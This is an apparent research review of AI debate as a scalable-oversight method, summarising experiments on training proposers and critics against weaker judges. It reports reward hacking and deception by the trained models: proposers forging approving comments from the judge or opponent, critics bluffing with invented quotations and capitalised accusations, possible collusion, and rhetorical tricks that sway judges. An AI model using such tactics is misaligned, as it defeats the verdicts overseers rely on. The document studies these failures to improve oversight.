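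To separate the two explanations, Wang compared combinations for which they predict different outcomes. A 3-billion-parameter judge is further ahead of the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge is of the 1.5-billion model. If the distance mattered most, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, it lost half of its initial ability to reject wrong answers after about 26 steps, while the 7-billion judge took about 90. A second pair of combinations supported the same conclusion.

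The eventual damage also correlated (−0.69) with how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training. The judge's size was a poor predictor across model families, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their initial ability to reject wrong answers. But twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The only judge smaller than the model it judged solved the problems about as well as that model, so this design has mostly not tested the case that matters most for debate, in which the judge is clearly weaker than the debaters.

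The wrong answers that Wang found the judges accepting were ordinary. In one, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the model gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted it. Wang describes the process as training that exploits false positives the judge had from the start. A failure is extremal only if keeping to ordinary outputs would have prevented it, and an addition error is an ordinary output. At least some of this damage came from training making a familiar mistake common, and a developer who screened for unusual-looking answers would have missed it.

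### Turning a strange answer into a small check

A critic could have dealt with Randy's pictures in one line by writing that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41. The same approach can work for answers the judge can't assess as a whole. A judge that can't follow a 5,000-word proof may still be able to see that its fortieth line divides by zero. The critic has to search the unfamiliar answer for a flaw, but the judge only has to check one step, and a developer can test the judge's ability to check single steps in advance.

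In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the helpful critics gave judges evidence they could check, such as an input on which a program fails or a grid that contradicts the proposed rule. When the critic can't find such evidence, the judge has to assess a general argument, which may be no easier than assessing the answer.

Arcadia Alignment published an example from a programming problem about buying machines for a factory. The proposer's program searched for the cheapest mix of two machine types by repeatedly discarding a third of the options. This is safe only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises. The strongest critique was correct that rounding can break this pattern, but none of its examples showed the program failing.

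One of them came close to a counterexample. It had one machine that handles 2 items and costs 3, another that handles 3 items and costs 4, and a target of 6 items. The critic miscalculated the costs but correctly concluded that the program worked for that target. With a target of 9 items, the program fails because it chooses a mix that costs 13, while three of the larger machines cost 12. A weak judge could have checked that sum far more easily than a claim about the shape of cost functions. On this question, selecting for the most damaging critiques made the chosen solutions less accurate.

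Adding a critic can also push the judge outside the range where it is reliable. A judge tested only on bare solutions hasn't been tested on solutions followed by hostile commentary, and the full transcript may be less like what the judge has seen before than the solution alone. Some of the judges studied by Elasky and colleagues did much less checking of their own after a critic had commented. In a follow-up post, they advise developers to confirm, before using debate on a new kind of material, that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. A single check at the start of training would not be enough, because both debaters keep producing new kinds of material.

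### Selecting from a full tree of debates

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n study directly tested whether a critic stops selection from going wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which is about 52,500 pieces of text per question, at a cost of around $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by answering "yes" or "no" in a single token, and the relative probability of "yes" served as the score.

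Because the researchers had the whole tree, they could calculate the outcome for any strength of selection on either side without generating anything new. They first calculated each solution's expected score when the critic picks the most damaging of m critiques. They then calculated which of n candidate solutions the proposer would pick based on those scores, and how likely that solution was to be correct.

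The 28 questions came from three sets: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles on coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, so that accuracy had room to rise or fall.

Without a critic, stronger selection on LiveCodeBench produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. On the visual puzzles, selection against the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A judge can be reliable on one kind of task and misleading on another, so we can't tell from its overall competence whether selection is safe.

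| Change to the protocol | LiveCodeBench | ARC-AGI-1 | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a critic | Reversed the fall in accuracy | Helped | Reduced judge hacking |
| Adding a rebuttal | Helped | Helped | Hurt |
| Selecting the strongest critiques | No measurable overall effect | No measurable overall effect | No measurable overall effect |

Adding a critic generally improved accuracy over selection against the judge alone. On the Lean proofs, however, the rebuttal made solutions win much more often while fewer of them were right. Extra computation may also explain more of debate's benefit on Lean than on the other two sets. When the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate, it did better than debate on Lean, but debate kept its advantage on the other two. Letting the judge reason before answering changed little on LiveCodeBench, except that selection without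 a critic became less harmful. The general pattern also held for 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet answered correctly only some of the time.

All 50 solutions came from an untrained model, so none can have been very unusual. If accuracy falls when the judge picks from twenty such answers, the judge must already rank wrong answers too high near the top of the ordinary range. This resembles Wang's finding and suggests that a judge's reliable range can be narrower than its average accuracy implies.

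The null result for stronger critics is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates get noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques, so the study couldn't detect a small benefit. The proposer also never reached the point of defeating the ordinary critic, which is when a stronger one might matter. The researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, and critics often listed several false flaws before a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. The researchers add that they tried few prompts, and that selection within one question can't reveal a trick that works on every question. Training can find such tricks, which may be why Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from critics that didn't train alongside the proposer.

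### Turning the pressure up by degrees

An experiment with images varied the pressure more finely. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells, trained a small network, the judge, to name what the image showed from four cells chosen at random, and then froze it. Without a critic, one agent named a class and revealed the four cells that best supported it. In debate, the agent named a class and then took turns revealing cells with an opponent that tried to lower the judge's confidence in that class. Both played by exhaustive search, so neither made mistakes.

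To control the pressure, the experimenters used quantilizers, which rank the available moves and pick at random from the best k. When k is 1, the agent always plays the best move. When k equals the number of available moves, the agent reveals random cells, which is the kind of evidence the judge was trained on.

The experiments used three sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing and photographs), each in its original form and in a version transformed to remove the simplest statistical clues. The table shows the percentage of images the agent classified correctly.

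| Images | Random cells | Lone agent, full pressure | Four-turn debate, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, transformed | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, transformed | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Photographs, transformed | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

The lone agent got worse on all six as the pressure rose, because it found rare sets of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong class. The opponent prevented most of this. But even at its best level of pressure, debate beat random cells by at most 2.9 points. The opponent kept the agent away from the judge's worst errors without giving the judge much new ability. Random evidence is also unusually informative in these images, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

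The opponent made the evidence harder for the judge to read. In four-turn debate on the transformed digits, the agent named the right digit 93% of the time, but the judge's own reading of the revealed cells was right only 76% of the time. With a lone agent at the best level of pressure, the judge's reading was right 79% of the time. A developer who keeps the agent's answer and discards the debate can accept the judge's lower accuracy.

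The experimenters also trained judges on the evidence that the agents chose. On the transformed clothing images, the lone agent named the right class 75% of the time, and two-turn debate scored between 75% and 76%. The comparison with the frozen judge isn't exact, because these judges could see the agent's claim and the agents searched fewer moves. Still, debate's large advantage disappeared once the judge learned what selected evidence looks like. That training required the correct label for every image, which developers won't have for the questions where they most need debate.

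## Tricks aimed at the judge, and what training runs show

A trick is anything a debater writes that helps it win without making its case sounder. A model can first produce one by accident, by writing an answer that misleads the judge. If the trick wins undeserved verdicts, training rewards the debater for using it again. The failure is adversarial when the trick persists because it wins.

### When exposure works

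A critic can neutralize a proposer's trick only if the critic notices it, gains more by pointing it out than by writing something else, and gets the judge to discount it.

Suppose that right answers win 70% of verdicts and wrong ones 30% when argued plainly, and that a trick raises these figures to 95% and 90%. Right answers still win more often, but their advantage shrinks from 40 points to 5. To neutralize the trick, the critic must notice and name it, and the judge must discount it. If each of these three steps succeeds nine times in ten, they neutralize the trick in 73% of debates, and the average advantage recovers to about 30 points. If the judge discounts an exposed trick only a third of the time, those figures fall to 27% and about 14 points.

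The proposer would still use the trick in both cases. If exposure only returns the verdict to what plain argument would have earned, the proposer gains when the trick works and loses nothing when it fails. To deter the trick, the judge has to penalize the proposer when it is exposed. If that happens in 73% of debates, a wrong answer with an exposed trick would have to win less than about 8% of the time, and a right answer with an exposed trick less than about 61%.

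The critic must also have no better move than pointing out the trick. If a bluff lowers the proposer's reward more than a true objection does, training will favour the bluff.

Noticing, naming and discounting tricks all depend on both players trying to win. Kenton and colleagues write in a post about their training experiment that even in theory debate gives an accurate signal only if they are, and that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Collusion gains the pair nothing within the game, because one player's gain is the other's loss, but two copies of a model might share an aim outside the game. Kenton and colleagues plan to start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and to rely on training to keep them competing.

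### Earlier results with stronger debaters

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training them, and found that this helped the judge in debate but hurt it in consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser. The comparison put consultancy at a disadvantage. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, the judge believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time.

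*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used a better judge and trained its debaters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts until its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One defended the correct answer to a question about a short story, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. The judge could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches, played out the debate after each, and trained the model toward the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's answer.

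Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant raised its win rate from 36% to about 50% but had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to debate's advantage. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time in debate and 75% of the time when it read two advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. It also did as well on one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as on two-turn ones.

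Having an opponent may have mattered more for what the models learned. By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultant quoted about 70% less, though that figure is noisy, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The researchers then tested both models with GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained against. Across training checkpoints, the debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultant had apparently learned some habits that worked specifically on the judge it trained against. The debater may have learned differently because an unsupported claim is less persuasive next to an opposing speech full of evidence.

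Because the researchers assigned each debater its answer, this experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers better.

### Training against a judge, with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested that directly. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic under different prompts, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen, was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They used an answer key to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was worse at the problems than the proposer.

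Both debaters could reason in private before writing the text the judge would read. Each run limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. About half of each training batch taught the model to propose and half to criticize. The experimenters also trained a proposer on the answer key, which gave a rough ceiling for what a judge-based reward could achieve.

To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It combines the counts of right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN):

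MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / sqrt((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones is 85% accurate and has an MCC of 0.58. If it later accepts 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy drops only to 77%, but its MCC drops to 0.24 because it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

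Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Accuracy on new problems rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
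| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (2.1 points out of 4.7). Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because their method treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and only one run used the answer key.

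The two-point gain is small, and the stability after the peak matters more. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and a developer who had one wouldn't need the judge. Without one, the developer has to stop training at an arbitrary point, probably after the peak. However, debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer and partly because the experimenters used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two players stable.

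### A proposer that writes its own verdict

The proposer without a critic learned to add comments to its solutions written as though they came from the judge or from Bob, the name its prompt gave to the opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such impersonations, and by 60% almost all did. It also wrote with great confidence, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed.

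In one published example, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always remains to be typed and always comes first. It then added a series of approving notes, including "Bob can't find flaws", and several remarks about being rewarded. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

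The correct answer is 704. Suppose k of the first seven letters are still in the pile. The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, which gives one order, or may type it at any of k + 1 points among the others. That makes k + 2 orders for each possible pile, and summing over all the piles gives 704. A critic could have refuted the proposer's answer in one sentence by pointing out that it ignores every case in which letter 9 was typed before lunch.

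As training went on, the judge's visible response shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its evaluation became more superficial. The judge's parameters never changed, so the text it was reading must have caused this. When a solution includes its own favourable review, the judge may copy that review instead of doing its own.

Kenton and colleagues tried two other remedies without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up the hacking. Requiring the proposer to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell more quickly after the peak.

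### What changed when the critic was there

With a critic, the proposer didn't develop the same tricks, although late in training it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents or how. The critic's presence alone may prevent impersonation, because a forged comment from Bob is unlikely to persuade a judge who can read what Bob actually wrote.

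Other errors had to be pointed out, and the transcripts include cases where this worked. In one, the proposer reduced a minimization problem to a cubic equation that had to have three real roots, then took its answer from a boundary value at which the cubic has only one. The critic explained the mistake within its 100-word limit, and the judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the proposer. In another case, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge checked the derivation and rejected the objection.

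The critic's useful objections mostly pointed to skipped steps or unjustified claims. It also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

The win rate can stay stable while both players improve at the same pace, so Kenton and colleagues tested for learning by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. They saw no clear sign of the two cycling through strategies that beat each other in turn.

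Training on the reward also overrode the players' instructions. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. In a separate test, the experimenters told the proposer to give wrong answers that would convince the judge. At first it followed this instruction, and it wrote in one solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then brought its peak accuracy close to that of an ordinary proposer, both with and without a critic.

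This result gives some support to the assumption that both players try to win, since training on the reward overrode a direct instruction to do something else. But Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild stress test. An instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than an aim the model has learned, and the players in the test had no way to coordinate.

### A weaker judge and a longer debate

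To test a judge that can't solve the problems itself, the experimenters turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The proposer without a critic quickly hacked this judge, and its solutions now contained lines such as "The judge is convinced."

Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. Accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the proposer trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, probably because that judge was already holding up.

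The weakened judge with a rebuttal had a lower MCC from the start than the standard judge without one, but the two declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues take this as a hint that the rate of decline matters more than the MCC level for lasting accuracy, although a lower level slows learning.

Faced with the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold or capital letters. When it made a valid point, it was nearly always about a copying mistake. The proposer's rebuttals also used bold type and capitals, and accused the critic in return. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when the debate included a rebuttal, possibly because the rebuttal directed it back to the disputed step.

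One published debate shows how a reply can help. The proposer had correctly found two numbers x and y with y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ. The critic found no error but urged the judge to check a derivative closely. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and restated what it showed, and the judge accepted the answer.

### When the critic hacks the judge

In preliminary runs, when the critic had no word limit and learned to win by writing at length, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic was now gaming the judge, as the proposer had before, and this did as much harm. Kenton and colleagues don't explain the collapse in detail, but part of the reason is that this kind of training compares the rewards of different attempts. If the critic wins almost every debate, right and wrong answers both get close to zero reward, so the comparison no longer favours right ones. The small differences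 in reward that remain may have little to do with correctness.

The critic has a structural advantage because it reads the finished solution and can tailor its attack, while the proposer must write something that survives an attack it hasn't seen. In their post, Kenton and colleagues argue that this is partly desirable because it forces the proposer to make its first answer overwhelmingly convincing. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may even lie, since the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer.

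The trained critic fell short of that ideal even with a word limit. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type and capitals and insisted that the judge had to rule against what it called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. With a 150-word limit it was more aggressive than with shorter limits and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

A word limit short enough to stop the critic from overwhelming the judge can also stop it from explaining a subtle flaw. An objection like the one about the cubic equation fits easily into 100 words, but explaining an error that depends on several distant parts of a long argument may take more. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar dynamics and similar peak accuracy, so a short limit may do little harm in competition mathematics. It would probably do more harm in reviewing a large program or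 a research plan. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players, and they would like to find a restriction that doesn't also limit what an honest critic can explain.

A further experiment suggests that persuading the judge is harder than spotting the error. The experimenters froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn much from, or too resistant to change. Elasky and colleagues saw a related problem in judges that summarized a critic's objection instead of checking it. Some errors may persist even after a judge has understood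 the objection.

The slow progress also helps to explain the bluffing. A critic gains nothing from identifying a real flaw if it can't get the judge to see it, and bluffing tactics such as writing in capital letters are easy to learn.

### Rising accuracy despite a dishonest critic

A concurrent training experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, had a different outcome. It used copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as the debaters, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the judge, and the harder problems from a standard mathematics benchmark. In the longer of its two debate formats, the critic spoke before and after the proposer's rebuttal and so had the last word.

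Proposer accuracy rose in every run, including one with no critic. Both debate formats finished between the run without a critic and a run that used the answer key. But in the longer format, after about 50 training steps, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

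So here the proposer improved even though the critic hacked the judge. This can happen while the judge still rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. In the unrestricted runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's dominance seems to have eliminated the difference in rejection rates.

The two experiments differ in several ways that might matter. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the benchmark, and suggest that the experimenters therefore handicapped it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 500 words. Critiques had the same limit, which was several times the limit in the Gemini runs and gave the critic much more room to pressure the judge. The run without a critic also kept improving, so there was no fall in accuracy for debate to prevent. The Qwen experiment is better evidence that a critic can become dishonest than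 that a critic protects the proposer.

The evidence for debate's advantage in that experiment is also weak. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the experimenters worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer alone. When the judge was a stronger model, identical to the debaters' own, the accuracy curves for debate and the proposer alone no longer separated, though the judge still rejected a growing share of correct solutions.

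The experimenters blame the rules more than the models, because the critic had the last word and no reason to be honest. They suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. The penalty would discourage bluffing, but someone has to decide which objections are spurious. If the judge decides, the proposer might trick it into penalizing a valid objection.

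### Does the critic have to train too?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic did about as well as an optimized one in best-of-n selection. The two results are compatible because training and best-of-n selection put different demands on the critic.

Suppose that the critic is fixed. The proposer's reward for an answer x is then

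R(x) = the average of U(x, y) over the critiques y that this critic writes about x

If the critic and judge are both fixed, the reward R depends only on x, so for the proposer they act as a single fixed judge, though probably a better one than the original. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws. A critic that keeps learning changes R as the proposer changes, and can start attacking a trick once it becomes common.

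Picking the best of ten or twenty answers from an untrained model may never reach those flaws, but training can make a rare habit appear in almost every answer, as happened with impersonation.

Tricks also carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer using an answer key, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. When they used a judge instead, the gap was smaller, and it widened less when they cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. A proposer in training can therefore learn how to impress a judge from a few problems and use the same tricks on others. Best-of-n selection does not capture this effect.

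The critic's prompt may be a simpler explanation than the proposer's adaptation. In the Gemini runs, the critic often conceded at first and had to learn not to. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade its critic to concede, so that critic may have started with much of what the Gemini critic learned in training. If so, a frozen critic with a stricter prompt might have done better in the training runs too.

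The evidence on both sides is limited. Kenton and colleagues base their conclusion on preliminary runs, which they report in one sentence together with runs that allowed draws. Both kinds of run performed about the same as the single-player baseline or worse. Kenton and colleagues don't say how the frozen critics behaved or how their prompts treated correct solutions. Arcadia Alignment calls its own result inconclusive.

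A direct test would be to freeze the critic partway through training and keep training the proposer. In the Gemini runs, the critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through, so a copy saved at that point should already be hard to bluff and unlikely to concede. If accuracy held up as well as it does with a critic that keeps training, the critic would have needed only to learn its role. If accuracy fell, the proposer would have found something the frozen critic couldn't catch.

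## Judge errors that no rebuttal corrects

A critic can explain a flaw perfectly and still lose, because the judge decides how much the explanation counts. A judge has a blind spot if it keeps overrating the same kind of answer after hearing a correct rebuttal. The proposer can learn to exploit a blind spot because the judge rewards the same kind of answer every time, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn.

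### A bias that averaging makes worse

In the earlier model of noise, an answer's score was its true value plus a random error, C = V + e. A systematic error adds a third term:

C = V + b + e

Here b is a bonus the judge gives only to answers with some feature, such as a confident tone or a conclusion the judge already believed.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, but the wrong one has a feature that earns a bonus of 1.5 from the judge. The judge's score for each answer also includes random error with a variance of 1. On average, the wrong answer scores 0.5 higher. The table shows what happens if the developer averages several of the judge's scores for each answer.

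| Scores averaged per answer | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 80 | 99.9% |

Averaging scores shrinks the random error e but does not change the bias b. With a single score, random error still lets the right answer win more than a third of the time, and averaging removes those chance wins.

A true rebuttal can reduce b only as far as the judge credits it. Let w be the share of the bonus that the judge withdraws after hearing the critic, so that 1.5(1 − w) remains. If w is more than a third, the right answer scores higher on average, and averaging more scores becomes useful again. At w = ½, the right answer wins 57% of the time with one score and 94% with 80. If w is zero, the figures in the table still hold, however good the rebuttal was.

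The critic gets no reward for an objection that doesn't sway the judge, so training teaches it to leave such objections out, even when they are true. A developer who later searches the debates for errors the judge missed may find no mention of them, even if the critic could have named every one.

### Verdicts that went against a correct objection

Judges sometimes rule against objections that are true and clearly put. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 24 debates in which its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ruled wrongly. Twelve came from ProntoQA, a test of step-by-step logic. In 11 of those, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other twelve came from a set of general-knowledge questions, and the judge's errors there had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous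 and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading.

Human judges make similar mistakes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues sorted these errors by cause. In 38% of the wrong verdicts that followed a debate, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to the judge's false intuition. Some verdicts had both causes.

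A tired judge who misses an argument might catch it on a second reading, in which case the error belongs in e and isn't a blind spot. A false intuition would probably mislead the same judge again. A developer could tell the two apart in an AI judge by running it many times on the same transcript. Random errors would make the verdicts vary, while a blind spot would produce the same wrong verdict nearly every time.

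### Do tricks cancel out?

Defenders of debate can reply that both sides can use the same tricks. If both debaters flatter the judge equally well, the flattery cancels out and the outcome depends on who is right. The table uses invented numbers to test this reply. Being right earns a debater 1 point with the judge, and using a trick earns 2.

| Who uses the trick | Right answer | Wrong answer | Result |
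|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 | Right answer wins by 1 |
| Only the side with the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | Wrong answer wins by 1 |
| Both sides | 3 | 2 | Right answer wins by 1 |
| Both sides, but it works only for wrong answers | 1 | 2 | Wrong answer wins by 1 |

The reply is correct when both sides use the trick and it works equally well for each, but some tricks don't meet that condition. A debater can exploit a false intuition only if the intuition favours its side, and Carro and colleagues found that debate could strengthen the mistaken beliefs they had given an AI judge. The roles in debate training are also unequal, because a proposer can hide an error in a long solution and a critic limited to 100 words doesn't have the room to do so.

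Even tricks that are equally available to both sides cancel only on average. Suppose each side's trick is worth 2 points on average but varies from debate to debate, with a standard deviation of 1. The right answer still leads by 1 point on average, but because of this added noise it now wins only 76% of the time.

Even if the trick's effects cancel perfectly when both debaters use it, training still rewards each of them for using it, because it raises a debater's score by 2 whatever the opponent does. An honest debater that refuses to use it will lose to a dishonest one that does. The developer ends up with a proposer that is right but manipulative, and if the manipulation is in the opening answer, users will still read it after the developer has discarded the debates.

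### How far rhetoric moves human readers

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues tested the case in which only one side uses a trick. Each of 369 participants read one of 68 debates about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use only facts from the story.

Four of the debates had no added manipulation. In the other 64, the experimenters had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to manipulate the reader in one of four ways, by anchoring them on an early impression, padding the text, using logical fallacies, or using professional-sounding jargon. Half of the rewrites helped the side accusing the culprit and half the other side, so the experimenters could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

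Together, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding. None was statistically significant alone, and the study did not establish which was strongest.

In this setting, the tricks seem to have mattered more than the truth. Readers identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The experimenters planned for equal numbers in each group, so overall accuracy was probably about 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap may be an effect of speaking order, as Liu and colleagues interpret it, or the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier, since each of the four stories kept the same speaking order throughout.

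The experimenters also screened the manipulated debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each debate, and the experimenters kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point shift therefore probably overstates the effect of ordinary padding or jargon. It may be a better guide to debate training, which also keeps whatever rhetoric has worked on a judge. Training could select more strongly, since it would test the rhetoric on the same judge the debaters need to persuade.

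The study doesn't show that these tricks survive a rebuttal. When the experimenters rewrote one side, they left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent was still replying to the original argument and never pointed out the fallacy or the jargon. Pointing it out might help, since the 88 readers who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. But the experimenters asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people may notice tricks more readily in a case they have already rejected. An experiment in which the opponent names the trick in half of the debates would measure w directly.

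### Skilled advocates and AI judges

AI judges also respond strongly to the quality of advocacy. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models of different ability wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges, some the same model with different reasoning settings, then ruled on random pairings of these arguments in 24,000 trials.

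Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments would have ruled for each advocate about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

These figures alone don't prove that the judges erred. The cases have no agreed right answer, and the stronger advocates may have made better legal arguments, which should persuade a judge. To separate content from style, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If weak advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In all eight contests between a model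 with the summary and the same model without it, the version with the summary won more often, usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore mattered somewhat, but supplying it removed little of the stronger advocates' advantage.

Some of the judges' errors came from the order in which the two sides appeared. Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between the strongest and weakest advocates with the two sides in reverse order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Three judges significantly favoured whichever side came first and five favoured whichever came second. The rest had no significant preference, but the order still changed many of their verdicts.

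GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, the judge that changed its verdict 58% of the time, had looked like the least persuadable judge in the main experiment. Yet when it was given only an argument against its initial view, it switched sides in 82% of trials, while GPT-5.1 did so in fewer than 20%. GPT-5-nano apparently resisted strong advocates because it couldn't distinguish stronger arguments from weaker ones. A developer who chose a judge because it was hard to persuade might end up with one whose verdicts are mostly noise.

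Each advocate in these contests wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's, so there were no rebuttals. Debaters in training are also usually copies of one model and start out equally skilled, so the results apply mainly to runs in which one side becomes more skilled than the other. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows whether human judges would be more or less persuadable in the same cases.

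### A judge with a security hole

In all of these cases, the trick shifts the judge's opinion and a strong enough reply could shift it back. A more serious objection to debate is that a judge may have the equivalent of a software vulnerability. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker sends a program more data than the program has set aside space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may let the attacker take control of the program, and after that correct input from anyone else is no defence.

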